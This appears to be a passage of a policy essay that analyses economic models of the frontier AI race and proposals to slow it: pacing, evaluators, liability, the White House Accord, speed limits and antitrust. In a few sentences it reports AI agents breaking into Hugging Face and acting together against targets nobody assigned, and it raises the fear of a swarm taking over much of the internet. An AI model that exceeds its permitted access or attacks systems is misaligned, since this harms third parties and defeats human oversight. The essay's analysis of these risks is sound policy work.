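Below 10 per cent, no threat or promise can keep firms pacing permanently, because a firm can secure at least the value of racing by going at full speed, whatever its rival does. Between 10 and 15 per cent, the firms are in something like an assurance game. Pacing can last because a firm that falls behind races until it has caught up, so a firm that breaks away gains no lasting lead. But if each expects the other to race regardless, both race. Above 15 per cent, racing is no longer stable, because a firm with a lead would rather hold the frontier at the threshold while the lead lasts, even against a rival that never slows down.

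Safety research can make pacing easier or harder, depending on what it achieves. If it raised the threshold from 50 to 80 per cent of full speed, the cutoffs would fall from 10 and 15 per cent to 4 and 6, because the firms would give up less growth by pacing. If it instead reduced the hazard above the threshold from 12 to 8 per cent, racing would be worth 7.69, and the firms would stop pacing and face an 8 per cent hazard every year instead of none. Safety research can backfire in Stafford and colleagues' model for a similar reason.

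Firms may also start pacing too late. If they are already above the threshold, their existing models remain dangerous while they wait for safety research to catch up. At a hazard of 12 per cent, two evenly matched firms would pause if they expected to wait less than about seven months, and otherwise keep racing. At 20 per cent, they would wait up to two years. Nobody knows where such a threshold lies for AI, so it is hard to say whether the companies could still keep to it.

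Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Managers who also cared about everyone else's losses would be more willing to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that development costs nothing. A real company saves money by training fewer models, which should make slowing down more attractive.

### Progress that rivals can't see

So far each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. In another version of the model, a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the result after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly speeds up then builds a lead before its rival can respond. Once the rival finds out, it races too, but it can't close the gap because both firms are then at full speed.

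With the same figures and a hazard of 12 per cent, pacing can last if the delay is no longer than about 3.2 years. At 10.5 per cent, the limit is about eight months, because pacing is only slightly better than racing and a small secret lead is enough to tempt a firm. Fiercer competition also lowers the limit. If *α* were 0.5 and *β* 0.3, the first cutoff would stay at 10 per cent, but the limit at a hazard of 12 per cent would fall to about eleven months. When the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last whatever the delay, because even a secret lead isn't worth the danger.

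A company might therefore benefit from letting outsiders see its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator such as METR, working inside the company, could shorten or remove the delay. Their analysis probably understates the value of this, because it assumes that a hidden model poses no danger until the company deploys it, yet OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

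### Why information helps in one race and hurts in another

These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a race can become more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities. The models differ mainly in whether rivals can respond to each other's choices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once, so a team that cuts safety to beat a close rival faces no response. If the rival could see the cut and match it, the team would gain nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other throughout the race, so information about a rival's conduct makes cheating less profitable.

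*Racing to Ruin* shows how rivals can hold back voluntarily even when they can only stop, not slow down. In its model, two firms advance at the same speed, a firm that stops can't restart, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither ever goes past the point at which it would stop if its rival had already stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because the rival has nothing to gain from going on alone. The same reasoning works with more than two firms, since each one that stops can count on the rest to follow. But if firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until there is a disaster.

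Faster news of a rival's stop isn't always better if each firm doubts that the other is rational. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational, and that otherwise the rival will never stop. Taking the model's unit of time as a year, suppose news of a stop takes three years to arrive on average. Both firms stopping at once is then an equilibrium, but so is racing until disaster. If the news takes one year, only racing remains an equilibrium, because the wait is now short enough for each firm to prefer to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. If it takes six months, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow quickly, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Such a small chance that the rival is rational is enough only because the example is extremely dangerous, with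 a hazard rate of 1 a year.

| Model | What firms learn about their rivals | Can they respond? | Effect of better information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Their capability | No | Often more danger |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Their capability | No | Less danger, unless a small lead is very likely to win |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on pacing | Their progress | Yes, by speeding up | Pacing is easier to sustain |
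| Fudenberg and Koh, on stopping | Whether they have stopped | Yes, by stopping | Usually less danger, but more if trust is limited and news still fairly slow |

AI companies release new models every few weeks and can change their plans when a rival does, so the theoretical models with repeated choices seem closer to the present situation. That could change near the end of a race, if one last training run would put a company permanently ahead and leave its rivals no chance to respond. An outside evaluator's report could reveal both how a company is behaving and how close it is to its rivals, which makes it harder to get the benefit of one without the risk of the other.

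### Two reasons to hurry

A company may hurry because it wants to beat its rivals, or because it ignores the danger that its speed creates for them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these causes. Its model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical companies each choose what share of their computing power to use for making their models more capable, and keep that share fixed. A catastrophe at any of them would ruin all three. Delay can reduce the danger by giving safety research more time.

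Gan calculates how much a further month's delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts it. Danger is measured as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards, so a hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year comes to 12 points. Three companies under a common rule would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 points, which makes up for getting their profits a month later. A company choosing for itself counts only its own loss, a third of what all three would lose, so it needs a reduction three times as large, or 0.75 points. Gan calls this the hazard externality. Delay also makes the company less likely to win a commercial prize for leading the market, which adds 7.5 points to the reduction it needs. A racing company therefore refuses the delay unless the hazard falls by about 8.3 points.

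Removing the two causes separately gives these results:

| What makes the companies hurry | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Only the contest for the prize | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Only the hazard externality | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither, as under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

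The causes reinforce each other. A company that counts only a third of the harm triples the weight of everything it gains from speed relative to the harm, including a better chance at the prize. How much each cause contributes therefore depends on which one Gan removes first. Ending the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule if it is done first, but only 39 per cent if it is done second, for an average of 65 per cent.

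The common rule in the table is also drastic, since it nearly stops capability research. Among rules that delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than a year, the best would use 7.7 per cent of computing for capability research and leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

### What goes into the 75 per cent

Gan takes two of the model's inputs, the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and the 18-month takeoff, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The contest therefore accounts for whatever speed the other motives can't explain. The 69 months under a common rule is a result of the model, but it depends on all these assumptions.

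Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule then reduces the chance to 3.8 per cent, so the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Ending the contest closes 69 per cent of this gap if done first and 20 per cent if done second. The average is 44 per cent, so the hazard externality is the larger cause. Racing is more dangerous than a common rule in both versions, but which cause matters more depends on how dangerous AI is.

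The calibration fails if the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8 per cent. The companies would then use more than half their computing for capability research even if there were no prize to win, so no level of competition could produce the assumed share. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are between 5 and 10 per cent. The risk should be higher in a full-speed takeoff, which those estimates don't assume, but they show that the calibration can fail at plausible levels of risk.

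The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger then falls within fewer months, so a company has more to gain by getting through them quickly. Competition still matters. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength and shortens the takeoff to a year or less, the companies spend as much on capability research as the model allows.

### When only one company slows down

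One company's restraint achieves much less in Gan's model than the same restraint by all three:

| Limit on capability research | Chance of catastrophe if one company keeps to it | Chance if all three do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% of computing | 57% | 6% |
| 5% of computing | 65% | 40% |
| 10% of computing | 68% | 52% |

When one company almost stops, its two rivals slow down too, but only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing. If they didn't slow down at all, the risk would still fall from 75 to about 61 per cent, because one of the three sources of danger would nearly disappear. Their response accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points by which the risk falls in total.

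Whether rivals slow down when one company holds back depends on how much of a company's value is at stake in the contest. With three companies, the other two slow down after a small act of restraint if the prize is worth more than three times what a company would have without it, and speed up if the prize is worth less than that. Gan's main example is exactly at that threshold, so a small act of restraint doesn't change the rivals' speed.

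This pessimism comes partly from the model's assumption that each company chooses one level of research for the whole takeoff period. A company therefore can't slow down for a few months, see whether its rivals follow, and speed up again if they don't. Companies can do this in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, and that makes restraint possible. Gan's figures are a better guide to the effect of slowing down regardless of what rivals do than to the effect of offering to slow down if they will.

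More safety spending doesn't remove the reason to hurry. In Gan's model, if every company raises its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of computing, racing companies also increase capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, taking computing power away from customers. The risk falls from 75 to about 54 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent if a common rule also limited their speed. The White House Accord of September 2026 asks companies for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so it would not slow the race in this model.

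### Publishing everything at once

Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately, so that all of them work from the same frontier. No company can then get ahead through its discoveries, because each one brings every company's arrival date forward equally. This arrangement also removes the hazard externality. Research that advances the shared frontier increases the danger to everyone in the same proportion as it speeds everyone up, so each company makes the same trade-off between speed and danger that a common rule would set. The companies therefore choose the coordinated pace without being made to.

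Publication gives a company's rivals the means to catch up. An evaluator allowed to see the company's progress can reveal that the company is ahead without doing so.

The result depends on immediate and complete publication. The best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and in Gan's calibration a four-month head start improves a company's odds against each rival by about 35 per cent. Companies would also have a reason to keep their best findings private. And publication would help foreign companies and criminals, which the model leaves out. Openness might therefore reduce the incentive to race while giving more people access to dangerous technology.

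### Unequal companies, newcomers and disagreement

Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing has two firms, one of which may be ahead. Gan's model can have more than two, but they are identical. The AI industry has several unequal companies, a case neither model covers. In the two-firm model, a leader that holds back lets its only rival catch up, and the two can then pace together. With several rivals, some further behind than others, the leader would have to decide how many to wait for, and a company far behind might refuse to slow down until it had caught up.

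A leader might persuade a weaker rival to leave the race by offering to share some of its technology. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a result by Stafford and Trager in which the leader has a reason to make this offer if the rival isn't too close behind. The idea draws on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both sides would need some way to check that the rival had stopped.

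New companies may also enter while the existing ones are holding back. Suppose two firms face a hazard of 12 per cent, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that a newcomer will appear and start everyone racing. With the earlier figures, pacing until then is worth about 6.35 years of current profit, compared with 5.88 for racing immediately, so the possibility of entry alone doesn't make pacing pointless. But this calculation ignores the profits the newcomer would take and the possibility that racing would have kept it too far behind to compete. Either could make the existing firms unwilling to hold back.

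Disagreement about the danger may be a greater obstacle. Both models assume that all companies know and agree on how dangerous the technology is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that even developers trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. In the pacing example, a firm that puts the hazard at 5 per cent values racing at 10 and pacing at 6.67, so it races. A rival that puts the hazard at 12 per cent would prefer both to pace, but it races too once it realizes that the other firm won't slow down. A rival that puts it at 20 per cent will hold back while it is ahead, but once the more optimistic firm overtakes it, slowing down no longer makes anyone safer. Letting each firm see the other's progress wouldn't solve this, because the optimistic firm would race even if it were certain that its rival would pace.

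## Which rules and agreements could reduce the pressure to race?

Trust alone won't stop a company from racing if it thinks the danger is small. Rules and agreements can change its decision by making winning worth less, making it pay for harm, letting others check on it, or limiting how fast anyone may release new technology.

### Sharing the prize

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever exceed a set share of the world's total output. Their main aim was to spread the benefits of AI, but the clause also makes winning the race less valuable to a company. The expected cost of signing is low while nobody knows who will win.

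Making the winner share the prize reduces the pressure to race more if the money goes to the loser. In the patent race against one equally fast rival, extra speed was worth 1.23*V* per unit. This would fall to 0.93*V* if the winner had to give a quarter of the prize to charity, and to 0.68*V* if that quarter went to the loser, because the payment would raise the loser's payoff as well as lower the winner's. However, companies that share their profits have less reason to compete on price or quality, and a court might well call the arrangement a cartel.

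A windfall clause would do little about the present race. If it applied to profits above 1 per cent of world output, roughly $1.2 trillion a year, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about fifteenfold from its October level before the company could owe anything.

A company may also drop its promise before it has to pay. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it reorganized in 2025. Altman said the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

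### Making companies pay for harm

Liability makes a company take into account harm that would otherwise fall on other people, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Zvi's blog post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should pay for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", and that obeying safety regulations should not protect them from lawsuits. Ball's (2025) draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would reinforce the common law, which judges develop case by case, as a way to hold AI companies accountable. The European Union goes further with a directive on defective products, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply. Under it, people harmed by faulty software, including AI, need not prove that the maker was careless.

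A legal standard of reasonable care is weakest when companies are racing. Courts often look at an industry's usual practice to decide what is reasonable, so if every company tests for a week, a week may look reasonable. Lawsuits also come years after the decision to hurry, and no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

To get around this last problem, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. For instance, if a model's escape does £10 million of damage, and the same carelessness had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a £1 trillion disaster, the company would pay an extra £1 billion. A large AI company could afford that, so it would have a reason to prevent the disaster. But the court would have to estimate the chance, and an estimate of one in 100,000 would reduce the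 extra payment to £10 million.

### Letting others check

An outside check may be enough to support restraint in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it must be combined with a penalty. In the first release game, a firm gained 2 by releasing early. If evaluators catch 90 per cent of early releases, a penalty of a little over 2.2 is enough to deter firms from releasing early. If evaluators catch only 40 per cent, the penalty has to be above 5.

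Outside evaluators miss more problems when companies limit what they can see. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised them the kind of access an employee has, much as regulators place supervisors inside banks. Zvi writes that the companies have let evaluators in but not kept the full promise, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Rivals most need evaluators to examine a company's newest research, which is also its most valuable secret. Zvi also doubts that a company would find it hard to game required risk reports.

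### Limiting speed

A shared rule on speed would restrain even a company that dismisses the danger. Alaga and Schuett propose one in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it, and other developers would be notified and pause work on similar models. Researchers would then investigate, and work would resume once the model met agreed safety thresholds.

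Under a scheme that requires rivals with similar models to stop when one company admits a problem, that company loses less than it would by pausing alone. It still loses something, though, so it has a reason to test less rigorously. The scheme also doesn't address dangers that the tests miss, and it could be illegal in the United States.

### From an open letter to the White House

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on 28 July, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The statement was not binding, but 867 named signatures are good evidence that the worry extended well beyond the few people who resigned.

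On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted together against targets nobody had given them. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

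He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He warned that some of this coordination would need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

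According to UA.News, Altman agreed almost immediately that frontier AI development needed to be paced, and Musk also expressed support, but Trump was sceptical. Rivals found it easier to agree that everyone should slow down than to say by how much. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reported that OpenAI opposed fully autonomous self-improvement until it could be done safely, and wanted international standards to solve the collective action problem.

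On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four promises. Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and to make sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that these controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator will also assess them, and an independent board committee will oversee the results.

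The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common auditor or single testing method. None of the four promises limits how fast a company may train or release models.

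The audits could still have helped companies trust one another, but under the Accord auditors report to each company's own board. A rival learns only that an audit took place, unless the company chooses to publish more.

### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI published competing plans within hours of each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a limit on the pace of the frontier as a whole. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would apply only to frontier companies, and Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power. Companies could not train or deploy models above a threshold without matching improvements in safety.

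Altman and Brockman, writing for OpenAI, argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI if it became too much smarter than them. They proposed limits that would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the limits | Capability thresholds that an expert agency would set | Thresholds based on perplexity and other tests |
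| What a company must show | Safety improvements that match the model's abilities | Adequate safeguards, starting with people's ability to monitor the model |
| Who enforces them | Regulators, who could block training, internal use or release | Not specified |
| Role of government | A federal law, with states free to go further | None specified |
| What the company is already doing | Delaying its next model and waiting 14 days before using new models for capability research | Publishing its perplexity figures |

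The plans differ most over who decides. OpenAI relies on shared standards among companies, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's plan names no one to verify them and no consequence for a company that breaks them. Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI had supported a federal framework earlier in the year, so its silence on government in November is weak evidence that it opposes one. But without enforcement, its plan would struggle to restrain a company in a prisoner's dilemma.

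Anthropic's speed limit is the most specific proposal in either plan. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the limit to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor, according to UA.News.

The cost of waiting depends on how much the new model would help. If it would make research *g* times as fast, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by

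*w*(1 − 1/*g*)

days, because the company keeps working at its old speed in the meantime. This assumes that the next model takes longer than the wait to build.

| How fast research becomes | Delay from a 14-day wait | From 60 days | From 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

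The rule would therefore slow research only a little while AI gives researchers slight help, and more as AI takes over their work. Companies would still have a reason to race, because each company's wait starts when its own model is ready. A company that finishes seven weeks before a rival can also start using its model seven weeks earlier.

Some critics think this is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build such AI first and because he thinks AI can be built safely. A ban would remove the reward for racing, but only in countries that enforced it.

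### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

Six days after Amodei's September essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would break section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against anti-competitive agreements. Deccan Chronicle's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google Made Illegal Agreement on AI Slowdown* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that a slowdown makes paid AI subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

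*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* rely on public statements and press reports rather than leaked documents. Amodei had written in an essay that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety fears are fake, but they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance.

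A company that slows down by itself does not break section 1, which applies only to agreements. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), written before the lawsuit, explains that courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause looks like one of these. Companies could instead make separate contracts with a shared auditor who decides when each must pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

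Safety may not be a good defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good. A judge might treat a catastrophic risk to outsiders differently, but a company would learn this only after years of litigation. Written commitments, checks and penalties make a pause more likely to last, but they also help to prove that an agreement exists.

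The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies made an agreement and didn't just say similar things. OpenAI and Anthropic released competing models four days after the suit, which suggests that any agreement to limit output wasn't working, but they could still have agreed to improve models more slowly. Stan described the case when it was two days old, and its progress since then is unclear.

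A Justice Department promise not to sue companies under antitrust law would not be enough, because consumers and state attorneys general could still sue. An exemption passed by Congress could also protect companies from private federal lawsuits. Congress has already given research ventures more limited protection. Since 1984, those that notify the government have faced only actual damages rather than triple damages, and courts must weigh the ventures' benefits.

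A law that required companies to pause would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its rivals. Companies may also lobby for such a law together, since American courts generally protect joint appeals to government, even when the resulting law would restrict competition. Amodei's request for legislation is therefore legally safer than OpenAI's plan for shared limits, unless a government adopts those limits.

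### What the law requires now

Existing laws mostly require companies to test their models and publish information about them, rather than delay releases. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attack, secure them and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also restrict a dangerous model or withdraw it from the European market. That could delay a launch in Europe but not stop a company from training the model elsewhere. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, which would be about $2.4 billion for Anthropic at its October rate of revenue.

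In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes California's and New York's laws and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws. Anthropic's company summary, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, lists the requirements in California and New York, which include published safety frameworks and reports on each model's abilities and risks. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law follows California's approach.

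California's law can affect the pace of releases indirectly, because a large developer must follow its own published framework. If the framework promised a delay, breaking that promise would be illegal. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned in less than seven minutes in October. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California separate from its own safety policy, giving the state one document and keeping another "for real".

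None of these laws limits the pace of releases or requires a waiting period. Companies can launch quickly and still comply with the American laws if they also do the paperwork quickly.

### Protecting the companies that asked for rules

Critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves rather than the public. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made this charge in 2025, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's warnings conveniently hurt his competitors. In October 2026, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. One of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws, UA.News reports.

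Some experts are suspicious of the timing of American companies' calls for a slower pace. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the researcher Kristy Loke points out that the calls came just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models were threatening the companies' sales, though she also believes their safety concerns are real. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting companies form a "safety cartel". But Amodei had been asking for AI regulation since at least 2023, before this competition was serious, so commercial worry can't explain his whole position, though it could explain part of his more recent call to slow down.

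The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas the public is watching the AI debate closely. That makes capture less likely while a law is being written, but not in the years after, when only the companies may still be paying attention.

Regulation has helped large companies before. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that after Europe's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, and concentration among those suppliers rose by 17 per cent as Google and Facebook gained share. Most of this change had disappeared by the end of that year, though it lasted in advertising.

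How an AI rule affects incumbents would depend on its design. Compliance costs of $50 million a year would be trivial for Anthropic but would take a tenth of the revenue of a newcomer earning $500 million. A capability threshold would restrain the leaders first and give others time to catch up. But if it also required safeguards that nobody can remove, it would protect the leaders from open-weight rivals, because users can modify open models. Amodei's exemption for smaller companies answers the objection that rules protect incumbents, but only until one of those companies reaches the frontier.

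### Foreign rivals and delayed benefits

An American limit could help Chinese companies catch up. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 90-day wait sets American companies back 30 days per generation of models. A seven-month lead would then last about seven generations, even if Chinese companies lost no time. If each model doubles the speed, the lead would last fewer than five. In either case, it would run out sooner if Chinese models also sped up research and faced no wait. Amodei wants to combine the limit with export controls on chips, which could slow China down too. Nobody has tested this combination, but based on these figures, American companies could probably keep their lead through a few short waits, though they might lose it after many if China doesn't cooperate.

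Slowing down also delays cures and other benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Sacks dismissed Amodei's approach as a "DMV for AI", referring to the American vehicle licensing offices notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Regulation therefore need not ruin an industry, but the delays it causes may still do harm.

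Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the danger. If advanced AI would bring the same benefits every year, and society discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, a year's delay loses about 5 per cent of their total value. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a disaster would wipe out all the benefits, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces that chance to about 5 per cent. A smaller reduction would be enough if the disaster also killed people or destroyed what they already have. People who would die during the delay may reasonably disagree, although a limit on new models would still let doctors and scientists use the existing ones.

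### Limits that nobody can measure

A limit works only if people can tell when a company has reached it. OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's prediction at each step is about as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely continuations, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

Companies divide text into different pieces, which makes their perplexity figures hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, but one divides it into 1,300 pieces and the other into 1,500. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second will have a perplexity of about 6.1 and look better. Measuring uncertainty per character would fix this, but companies would still have to use the same passages and make sure that no model had seen them in training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also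 admits that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's own figures.

Anthropic's plan has a similar gap. Diario TI notes that Amodei gives no values for his thresholds and would leave them to an agency. The wait of 60 to 90 days is easy to measure, but it starts only when a model is much more capable than the last one. A company could avoid the wait by releasing its improvements in small steps. OpenAI released the models between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 in small steps, for commercial reasons.

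Lawmakers have also left such details until later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law because it gave much more detail on overriding state rules than on measuring risk or choosing assessors. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that countries and American states still disagree on key definitions and on which developers their rules should cover.

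Computing power is easier to measure, so the European Union and California use it to decide which models their laws cover. The European threshold for the strictest duties is 10²⁵ calculations during training, and California's is 10²⁶. But researchers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. If efficiency doubled every year, a model trained under a fixed cap after three years would be as capable as one trained with eight times as much computing at the start. A fixed cap would slow companies down without stopping them, and regulators could lower it if progress remained too fast.
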